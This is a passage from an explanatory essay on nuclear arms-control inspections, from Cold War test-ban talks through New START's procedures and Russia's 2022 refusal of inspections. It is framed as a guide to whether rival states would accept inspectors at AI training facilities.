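# Russia's suspension of New START inspections and what it implies for inspecting AI facilities

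## On-site inspection in arms control and its decline

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and let each send inspectors to the other's bases to check compliance. The two governments agreed to halt inspections in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, after 328 had taken place, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired almost six years later.

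In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's limits informally for a year. The United States never formally replied (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026), and President Donald Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and set no timetable (The Korea Times,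 *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Some researchers now propose similar inspections for the data centres where companies train the largest AI models, so that rival governments could check each other's compliance with limits on AI. Would Russia, China or the United States let such inspectors in, and what does the loss of the nuclear inspections imply about their willingness?

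### What inspectors add to satellites

States check each other's weapons mostly from a distance, using their own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring, which treaties call "national technical means". New START let the United States and Russia use these means, and forbade either country to interfere with the other's or to conceal weapons from them.

Satellites are good at monitoring large, fixed objects such as missile silos, but worse at tracking missiles on mobile launchers, which can move at night, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Satellites also can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. One missile can carry several, so a limit on warheads is hard to check by counting missiles. New START's inspectors therefore counted reentry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere,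 and the weapons loaded on bombers, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. After nearly three years without inspections, the US government warned in a report that their absence threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit. In the same report, it judged that Russia had probably stayed under the limit through the end of 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. American analysts could still make an estimate, but they had less evidence to check it against.

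In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a facility to check what its owner has declared. Inspections depend on data exchanges, in which each side declares the numbers and locations of its weapons (twice a year under New START), and on notifications, which a treaty requires when a weapon moves or changes status. Notifications can be detailed. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required each side to report a missile's journey within 48 hours of its end and to include the missile's position at least once every four days along the way (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987).

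The declarations make a small number of visits effective. Inspectors need only count what is at a base and compare it with the declared figure, and a mismatch at one base casts doubt on the whole declaration. The host does not know which base inspectors will choose, so it has a reason to keep every entry accurate.

### How rivals came to accept inspectors

According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, the United States proposed on-site inspection to the Soviet Union for more than thirty years with little result. The two governments came closest to agreeing on inspections in the winter of 1962–63, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious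 tremors.

By then the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had accepted a few visits in principle, and the argument turned to how many, starting with a misunderstanding over what the American negotiator, Ambassador Dean, had said. Khrushchev believed Dean had said two to four a year might be enough. President John F. Kennedy replied on 28 December 1962, in the *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, already down from a range of twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspection was unnecessary in general, but would allow two or three visits a year solely to get an agreement.

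By April the dispute was over whether to allow three inspections or seven. The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first, according to a joint letter that Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent that month, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and expected the rest to follow easily. Kennedy and Macmillan wanted to know how the inspections would work before agreeing to a number. Neutral countries suggested a quota spread over several years, which might have let both sides compromise without appearing to give way. The governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

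Soviet officials feared that inspectors would spy. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution on the journey to a site, and conceded that a suspicious tremor might come from near a sensitive defence installation. The fear of spying explains well enough why Khrushchev disliked inspection, but it explains the gap between three and seven inspections less well, since a spy could do a good deal of damage in three visits. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should tolerate, which seems a better explanation.

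For the next two decades, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside each other's territory. Talks on a freeze in 1964 failed, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, on similar limits, succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites. Inspectors got their first real opening in 1986 with the Stockholm Document, a modest agreement under which 35 states let small foreign teams observe large military exercises. The host could not refuse an inspection, but states used this right only five times in 1987, by Harahan's count.

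The breakthrough was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total. Many of these travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites were not enough to verify compliance. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans had asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials also realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

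The second round went better because the request shrank and the Soviet position moved. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the Soviet side agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to a history of the negotiations, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). The final treaty gave inspectors a list of places and a timetable:

- In the first 60 days of inspections, from 1 July 1988, American teams of ten could visit 130 Soviet missile sites and related facilities. Soviet teams could visit 31 American ones.
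- After that came short-notice inspections at listed sites, up to 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for another five, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records.
- Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one factory, around the clock, for between three and thirteen years.

The Americans chose Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that was closed to foreigners and whose plant had assembled the SS-20 missile. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. There they checked every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The Votkinsk plant also built missiles that the treaty allowed, so the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned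 type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

American officials described the INF Treaty to Congress as a forerunner of something larger, and in July 1991 the two countries signed START I, which extended inspections to long-range weapons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that the lower-stakes missiles came first and the higher-stakes ones after. Baker also finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty, START I or New START. A violation that nobody detected would not appear in the record, but monitoring did catch the few serious violations that have come to light.

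### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman use a bargaining model to explain why inspection is so rare if it works. In the model, one state might secretly build weapons, and another wants assurance that it will not. Both would be better off with a deal, because an arms race or a war would harm them both. The argument has four steps.

First, the deal has to make cheating unattractive. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a secret build-up in a given period, λ the chance that the build-up succeeds in that period, and k its cost. Let G be what the cheat gains by getting the weapons, and S the surplus that the deal creates, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward and then take away. With δ as the discount on future gains, the deal holds when

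δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the expected loss from exposure. A build-up is exposed either when it succeeds and the weapons appear, or when monitors catch it before it succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. The larger that gain, the higher τ has to be, which sets a minimum level of monitoring. Satellites and spies may be enough to reach that level. If they are not, the state has to admit inspectors.

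Second, inspections reveal more than whether a country is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how somebody might attack it.

Third, that knowledge improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. If the monitoring state learned enough, it would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. This limits how much monitoring the inspected state can safely allow.

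A deal with inspectors is possible only if the minimum access needed to verify compliance is less than the maximum the inspected state will accept. The model implies that if access revealed only compliance, the two states could always find a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The obstacle is that access also reveals other information.

A government may refuse inspectors because it is cheating or because it fears what else they will see, and outsiders find it hard to tell which. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein's palaces in Iraq were large enough to hide weapons work, and only a search could rule it out. But he also lived in them, and a search would have exposed how his guards protected him at a time when the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.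 But it kept obstructing visits to such places, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon, because small items that resemble civilian goods require closer inspection than battleships do. It also depends on what else is in the building. Between the world wars, for example, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were.

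Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal only because the trade-off already rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. The INF talks only partly support that reply. The narrower inspection plan reduced the risk to secrets, but Soviet leaders also changed their minds about how large the risk had been. They decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Different leaders might have believed the generals.

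### The decline since the 1990s

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses Uppsala University's arms control database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance was checked. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Nearly 40% of all the agreements had no oversight.

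These counts are an imperfect measure of inspection. The top category is meant for agreements checked by an independent body, but it includes New START, whose parties inspected each other. The article also lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as an example of independent inspection, though the first of those agreements relied on satellites. The counts also cover only new agreements, so they miss inspections under older ones. START I, for example, stayed in force until 2009, through most of the decade with a count of zero. Still, the drop is too steep for these problems to account for it. Tefera and colleagues attribute it to the loss of mutual trust. That explanation fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's model, in which good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary.

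*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), from a second Uppsala project, scored the strength of verification in 31 agreements on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the results.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
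| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The score combines six variables, weighted by the researchers. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each get a weight of 2.0. Whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover each get 1.5. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions for national technical means get lower weights because the researchers judged that they do not directly verify anything. Someone who cares most about independent inspectors could reasonably disagree, and the project's online tool lets users set their own weights and see how the ranking changes. Because the ranking depends on these choices, the two-point gap between START I and New START means very little, but the 45-point gap between START I and the Seabed Treaty is harder to attribute to the weights.

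Miars and colleagues also found that a weapon's danger only loosely predicts how strictly it is verified. Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than the others, with many exceptions. They think the American and Soviet treaties score highest because both sides had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. However, the scores measure what a treaty provides for, not whether the parties are carrying it out. The April 2026 project gave New START its score of 56.84 two months after the treaty expired and six years after the last inspections.

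## How New START inspections worked, 2011 to 2020

New START came into force on 5 February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its central limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers. The last limit included launchers with no missile in them. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty silos and submarine tubes that it could fill if it abandoned the treaty.

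START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, the most that type had carried in flight tests, because satellites could not count them. In *The New START Verification Regime* (Gottemoeller, 2020), New START's chief American negotiator explains that this rule overcounted the warheads on American submarine missiles. Each missile was recorded as carrying eight, although some carried no more than four. New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile.

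The treaty kept an artificial rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20 weapons. It did so because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, and inspectors would have found nothing on the aircraft to count. The treaty did not limit or track warheads in storage.

### How the parts checked each other

The verification system had six main parts: data exchanges, notifications, identifying numbers on weapons, exchanges of flight-test data, inspections, and a joint commission.

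Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, and again when it reached its destination. The United States could use satellites to look for the missile at both places. Each missile carried a unique identification number that Russia applied and could never change. When a crew loaded the missile into a launcher, Russia notified the United States again, because the missile and its warheads now counted as deployed. Twice a year, Russia declared its total of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. Inspectors who later visited the missile's base could read its identification number and compare it with the records.

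A false entry therefore risked contradicting other records or what inspectors found. If Russia had put an unreported missile at a base, inspectors might have found that its identification number was not in the database. If it had loaded extra warheads onto a reported missile, it would have had to falsify the base's total as well and hope that inspectors chose a different missile.

The identifiers nearly didn't make it into the treaty. By Gottemoeller's account, Russian negotiators raised many objections, including a claim that inscribing numbers on missiles would interfere with their flight. The argument went up to the two countries' top military officers and then to Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev. They settled on the serial numbers that each military already used to track its own weapons.

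Each side shared recordings of telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a flight test, from up to five launches a year. Under START I, telemetry had helped to establish how many warheads each type of missile could carry. It was less important for checking New START's limits, because inspectors counted warheads directly. Gottemoeller describes the exchange as a way to build confidence.

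Disagreements about inspections went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a body of American and Russian officials that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. It handled small technical questions, such as whose radiation detectors inspectors would use, and larger complaints about compliance.

### A visit to a missile base

Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines or bombers. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out the procedure in detail.

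The visiting country announced that a team was coming, but the team leader didn't name the base until the team had landed at an agreed airport, and had four hours from arrival to do so. The host then had one hour to restrict activity at the base. After that, it could not take missiles or mobile launchers off the site, move submarines out of the surrounding waters, or start work to add or remove reentry vehicles.

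Inspectors brought their own tape measures, compasses, flashlights, calculators, seals and, for some visits, a neutron detector. They could not use personal electronics at the site. If they wanted a photograph, their escort took it from an agreed angle with the host's camera. They used the host's satellite receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They had tested it beforehand at two known locations, one chosen by each side, and sealed it in a case for the journey.

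At the base, the host declared how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile to check. This order made the host commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check.

For a missile in a silo, the check went as follows:

1. The inspectors stood within 50 metres of the silo, or farther away if they could not get a clear view, and watched its rim from the moment the door opened. The host had to satisfy them that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held reentry vehicles.
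2. The crew detached the missile's front section, which carries the reentry vehicles. Each inspector could look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole section had come off.
3. The inspectors followed the vehicle carrying the front section to a separate room, which they had the right to search for other reentry vehicles before work began.
4. The crew removed the protective shroud and covered the reentry vehicles, out of the inspectors' sight. Meanwhile the inspectors could watch the exits or seal them.
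5. Each inspector viewed the covered front section for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away, and counted the reentry vehicles.
6. The inspectors checked the room and the space under the shroud again, in case the crew had taken a reentry vehicle off before the count.

The host could also open the front section at the silo itself, and submarine missiles followed a similar routine.

Some missiles also carry decoys, which under a cover can look like one more warhead. If the host declared an object non-nuclear, it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction, and could choose to do so with a neutron detector. The crew could carry the object at least 50 metres from the front section, where the detector would not pick up neutrons from the real warheads. The escort first took two readings of the natural background and averaged them. With *B* as that average, the object passed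 if its own average reading was no higher than

*B* + 4√*B*

If the background was 100 counts, for example, the threshold was 140. Random counts typically differ from their average by about its square root, in this case 10, so chance alone was unlikely to push a count over the threshold. The result showed very little beyond whether the object gave off many more neutrons than its surroundings.

### What the host could hide

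The host never had to show inspectors an uncovered reentry vehicle. It could use hard covers, soft covers or a mixture, and could also cover the platform the reentry vehicles sat on, but inspectors still had to be able to count the reentry vehicles. They could measure a hard cover before the crew put it on. The negotiators spent a good deal of time on how pliable a soft cover should be, so that it could not hide a second warhead.

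The inspectors did not learn whether a reentry vehicle contained a working warhead. They didn't need to, because the treaty counted every reentry vehicle on a missile as one warhead, so a fake would have counted toward the host's own limit. The inspectors needed proof only when the host wanted to exclude an object from the count, and the host had to provide it.

Both militaries could accept the inspections partly because covers protected the design of their weapons. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the covers reduced what inspectors learned about the weapons without much reducing what they learned about compliance. Inspections also disrupted the bases, which largely had to stop work while foreigners were there. The disruption sometimes lasted for days and was especially hard on submarine crews, who go to sea on strict schedules. New START limited this burden by having inspectors open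 one missile per visit and by ruling out a second inspection of the same base in the same year.

These limits suited the Americans as well as the Russians. In a foreword to *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), Gottemoeller writes that the United States may want the most intrusive checks possible on Russia, but its own air force and navy would have to put up with the same checks. She says the United States will not accept checks that slow operations too much or reveal too much about American warheads.

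### Type Two inspections

The other eight inspections a year were Type Two, at places without deployed missiles: storage depots, repair shops, test ranges, sites where crews scrapped or converted weapons, and bases that a country had declared closed. The host again had an hour to freeze the site. Inspectors had no mounted warheads to count, so they mostly read identifiers, measured missiles and compared what they found with the declared inventory.

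Inspectors also checked that weapons no longer counted toward the limits really had been destroyed or converted. Looking could be enough to confirm that a missile had been scrapped or a silo destroyed. Converted weapons were harder to check. A nuclear bomber converted to a conventional one kept flying, so inspectors had to look for particular features that distinguished it from the nuclear version. For a converted submarine tube, they could measure the inside and check that parts needed to launch a missile were missing.

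### The odds of catching a false declaration

Critics of the treaty asked how ten Type One inspections a year could verify a force of more than a thousand warheads. How likely these inspections are to detect cheating depends heavily on how a country cheats.

Suppose a base has 30 missiles and 6 of them carry more reentry vehicles than the host declares. Inspectors who choose one missile at random have a 20% chance of finding a false declaration. If the same proportion of missiles is falsely declared at ten bases and inspectors check one missile at each, the chance that they find no false declarations is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one.

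Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists made the same argument during the debate over the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011). Oelrich calculated that ten inspections would have about a two-thirds chance of exposing a country that cheated on only 10% of its missiles.

The odds of detection fall sharply if the country confines its cheating to one base. Inspectors then find honest declarations on the other nine visits, and they can't return to the base with the cheating until the following year. If there are more bases than visits, they may not get there at all. The table compares three cases, assuming that inspectors make ten visits a year, choose bases and missiles at random, and get no hints from satellites.

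| Where 6 of 30 missiles have false declarations | Chance of detection in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| At all ten bases | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| At one base out of ten | 20% | 67% |
| At one base out of twenty | 10% | 41% |

In practice the odds could have been somewhat worse, because visits to bomber bases counted toward the same ten inspections. They could also have been better, because inspectors could go wherever satellite pictures or odd notifications had made analysts suspicious.

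However, the cheating that is hardest to detect also gains the least. Putting three extra warheads on each of six missiles at one base would give a country 18 more, about 1% of the treaty limit. Doing the same at ten bases would give it 180, or nearly 12%, but inspectors would probably catch it within a year. Gottemoeller judges verification by a standard she credits to the American negotiator Paul Nitze, that monitoring must detect cheating before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. Ten inspections look adequate by that standard, though they could never establish the exact number of Russian warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* acknowledges that some uncertainty about that number would have remained even with inspections and full data.

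One wrong figure might have been a clerical error, so the United States would have needed to see a pattern of mismatches before concluding that Russia was cheating.

### Nine years of inspections

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in the first year, according to the U.S. State Department, and both seem to have kept doing so. The Arms Control Association reported that they had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications by February 2018. Two countries using every inspection for seven years would reach exactly 252. The final total of 328 is four more than they would have reached in nine full years, which fits with the pandemic halting inspections a few weeks into the tenth.

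The notifications continued after the inspections stopped because they did not depend on travel. The two countries had exchanged 21,727 notifications by the spring of 2021, nearly 860 of them since the previous September, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*.

In February 2018, both countries announced that they had met the treaty's central limits by the deadline. The United States had met the limit on launchers and bombers partly by converting some of them so that they no longer counted. Russia said in its announcement that it could not confirm that the conversions had worked, a complaint it maintained for years.

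Russia's complaint covered 56 launch tubes for Trident missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. The US Navy had disabled the tubes, four on each of its 14 missile submarines. The US Air Force had converted the bombers to carry only conventional weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* describes. Russia also objected that the United States had renamed some silos "training silos", a category not in the treaty, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal.

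The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, which was the treaty limit, so counting any of the disputed tubes and bombers would put it over. In May 2021, the Russian foreign ministry added four silos to the disputed items and accused the United States of exceeding the limit by 101 (The New Daily, 2021).

In a statement of 27 February 2018, reported by TASS, Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the converted weapons were unable to carry out their old role. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, went further in an interview quoted by Interfax. He said Russia could not verify that the conversions were irreversible, and that the United States could potentially put up to 2,000 nuclear warheads back on the converted weapons. That figure looks high, because eight warheads for each converted tube and twenty weapons for each converted bomber would come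 to fewer than 1,300.

The State Department replied that it had shown Russian officials the converted tubes and bombers, and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

Russia's weaker complaint was that converted tubes could still launch missiles, which would have breached the treaty if correct. Its stronger complaint, that the conversions could be reversed, asked for more than the treaty seems to have required. On submarines refitted for cruise missiles, for example, the inspection rules let Russia check that nobody had "reconverted" a launcher, which would make little sense if conversion had to be permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) also describes the conversion rules as far less demanding than those of START I, and says they gave both countries more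 flexibility. Still, Russia had reason to worry that the United States might restore weapons in a crisis.

The two governments argued in the Bilateral Consultative Commission about the conversions but did not resolve the dispute. Russia evidently found it tolerable at that stage, because it went on inspecting American bases for two more years and agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty by five years.

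The American complaints were mostly about the treaty itself. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said the treaty had "a very weak verification regime" with loopholes the Russians were exploiting. Less than a month earlier, the State Department had reported that Russia was complying with the treaty.

### Did New START verify less than START I?

Billingslea was repeating an argument from the 2010 ratification debate. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, whose subtitle calls the new system "Potemkin Village Verification", lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START I and argues that only two of the old treaty's verification provisions survived more or less intact. Critics pointed out in particular that inspections fell from 28 a year to 18, that the United States no longer had inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk factory, and that the countries shared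 much less telemetry.

On the number of inspections, Gottemoeller replies that New START combined tasks that START I had kept separate. A Type One inspection checked both the warheads on a missile and the inventory of the base, which had previously taken two visits. If each Type One inspection counts as two, New START's total is 28, the same as START I's.

American inspectors also had fewer sites to visit. START I had covered 70 sites in four former Soviet republics, while New START covered 35, all in Russia. Admiral Mike Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per site as before. That is true only if each Type One inspection is counted as two. The average number of actual visits per site rose only from 0.4 a year to about 0.5.

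New START clearly improved on START I by having inspectors check the actual number of warheads on a missile. Under START I, they checked only that the missile carried no more than the maximum assigned to its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The loss of telemetry therefore mattered less, and Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, said the United States didn't need telemetry to monitor compliance.

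The critics had a better case on Votkinsk. Gottemoeller argues that the monitoring there was expensive and had outlived its purpose, since the inspectors had found no new SS-20s in almost twenty years. Russia eventually broke the INF Treaty with a cruise missile made elsewhere, and the United States discovered the missile by watching flight tests from a distance. The George W. Bush administration had already left factory monitoring out of its 2008 proposal for a new treaty.

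The inspectors at Votkinsk were therefore probably not worth their cost as a way to catch INF violations, but they had given the United States its own count of the missiles leaving the plant. Under New START, the United States had to rely on Russia to announce each missile 48 hours before it left, and on satellites to detect any that Russia didn't announce.

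## The halt to inspections, 2020 to 2022

When the United States and Russia paused inspections in March 2020, neither accused the other of breaking the treaty. *Trust Without Verification* (Schneider, 2022) points out that in early 2022 the State Department still certified to Congress that Russia was complying.

The two governments had been discussing how to restart inspections since mid-2021 but could not agree on terms. The Bilateral Consultative Commission, the natural place to settle them, last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*.

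Russia then invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States suspended the strategic stability dialogue, a separate set of talks meant to prepare for a successor to New START, but the treaty's own routines continued. On 1 March, a few days after the invasion, the two countries exchanged data on their nuclear forces. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists called this "nothing short of amazing", as Bugos reported in *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (2022). In April, Russia gave the required warning before testing its new Sarmat missile, according to Wan's *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*.

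### The American notice and the Russian refusal

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its inspectable facilities from inspection. The Russian Foreign Ministry announced the exemption that evening in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022), although *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* dates it to 9 August.

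Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said the American notice "worked as the trigger" and looked like "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022). Under the treaty's ordinary rules, the notice would not have been a provocation, because a country had to give only 32 hours' warning before its inspectors landed. But the two governments disagreed about whether those rules applied again. The United States held that they did, once the agreement to pause inspections had lapsed. The Russian Foreign Ministry objected that Washington was trying to restart inspections "without prior arrangement". A year of talks had produced no agreed procedure for ending the pause, so the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

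Russia described its refusal as temporary. It promised to cancel the exemption as soon as the two sides had solved the problems with restarting inspections, and to keep observing the treaty in the meantime. Later that month, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both countries accepted draft language committing them to "the full implementation" of New START and to negotiations on a successor, the Arms Control Association reported. Russia then blocked the conference document over its references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine.

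### Did the treaty allow a blanket exemption?

Russia relied on paragraph 5 of Section I of Part Five of the Protocol, the detailed rules attached to the treaty. DFNC's *Temporary Measures*, an article on a Russian defence website, reproduces the paragraph, which lets the host country temporarily exempt "appropriate facilities" from inspection in exceptional cases and for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty". The host must notify the other country through diplomatic channels and explain why.

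Russia met some of these conditions. It sent a diplomatic notice and gave reasons, and a pandemic is exceptional by most standards. The clause sets no time limit and no maximum number of facilities, so Russia could argue that exempting all of them might be "appropriate" in some circumstances.

That reading makes the word almost meaningless. It would also let either country cancel the other's 18 inspections a year by sending a letter, even though the same section of the Protocol obliges each country to facilitate inspections. The clause also protects a country as host, while Russia's main complaint was that its own inspectors could not get to the United States. Closing Russian bases to inspection could help them only by putting pressure on Washington.

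The pandemic was a better argument, because it also gave Russia a reason not to host inspections. The Foreign Ministry cited more than 120,000 new Covid cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day in the United States, and said it wanted to protect both countries' inspectors. But health precautions could have reduced much of that risk, and the ministry put far more weight on travel in its statement.

*New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, says both sides agreed that exemptions should be infrequent. The negotiators meant them to keep inspectors away from facilities involved in operations that were important to national security but unrelated to the strategic relationship between the two countries. The analysis gives the examples of an air base supporting a military operation and a site badly damaged by a natural disaster.

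On that understanding, Russia could have made a fair case for exempting a base whose bombers were flying missions against Ukraine. The same reasoning is much harder to apply to every missile base, submarine base and storage depot at once. The State Department made a similar argument in its January 2023 report to Congress, saying the clause was for specific conditions at specific facilities and that Russia had not named any.

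The analysis is an American account of a joint understanding, and Russian negotiators might remember it differently. But the analysis was written to explain the treaty in general, not to answer Russia's refusal, and its explanation fits the treaty's wording better than a blanket exemption does.

In August 2022 Russia claimed that its refusal of inspections was within the treaty's rules. It could instead have called the refusal a countermeasure, which is a reversible breach that international law lets a state commit in response to another state's breach. Russia would then have had to concede that it was departing from the treaty and show that the United States had broken the treaty first.

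### Visas, flights and closed airspace

Russia's practical complaint was stronger than its legal one. After the invasion, regular flights between Russia and the United States stopped, and American allies and partners closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, including those carrying inspectors. Countries along possible routes tightened visa requirements for Russian inspectors and flight crews. The Foreign Ministry said it had raised the airspace problem with the countries concerned and received no answer. American inspectors faced no such difficulties travelling to Russia, so in Moscow's view restarting inspections would have given the United States "unilateral advantages".

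On 16 August, U.S. State Department spokesman Ned Price replied that sanctions were fully compatible with the treaty and did not stop Russian inspectors from coming. The department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) later added that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that Russia's designated inspection aircraft had "viable air routes", and that inspectors could also take commercial flights.

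These replies only partly answered the complaint. The treaty allowed inspectors to use scheduled commercial flights, but without direct flights they would have had to change planes in a third country, and an American visa would not help an inspector who also needed a transit visa there. Gottemoeller (2025), in *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires*, argues that the treaty solves the travel problem because it obliges each country to accept the other's inspectors. That is true of American visas and landing permission for inspection aircraft, but the treaty bound only the United States and Russia, and some of the obstacles were in transit countries.

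Russia may well still have had a usable route, because an aircraft can fly from its Pacific coast to the American west coast without entering a third country's airspace. But the treaty assigned each inspection site to one of two entry airports, so a single route might not have given Russia access to every base.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious these obstacles were. The State Department said it kept discussions about carrying out the treaty confidential, as Bugos reported in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (2022). But the obstacles look solvable, since Russia was entitled to only 18 inspections a year. The United States also had a strong reason to ask its allies for exceptions, because its own inspectors could not return to Russia until the two sides settled the matter.

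Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thought Russia wanted to agree on formal terms for restarting inspections that took the new circumstances into account, perhaps at a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission. He also pointed out that both countries still had reasons to inspect. The Americans wanted to see the Sarmat and to look again at Avangard, a hypersonic weapon. The Russians wanted to settle the old dispute over converted Trident launch tubes and, eventually, to examine the next generation of American bombers, submarines and missiles.

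### The cancelled meeting in Cairo

On 1 September, the White House made restarting inspections a condition for talks on a successor treaty, according to *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022). The two governments then scheduled a session of the commission in Cairo, starting on 29 November. It would have been the first in about a year, with inspections as one of the main subjects.

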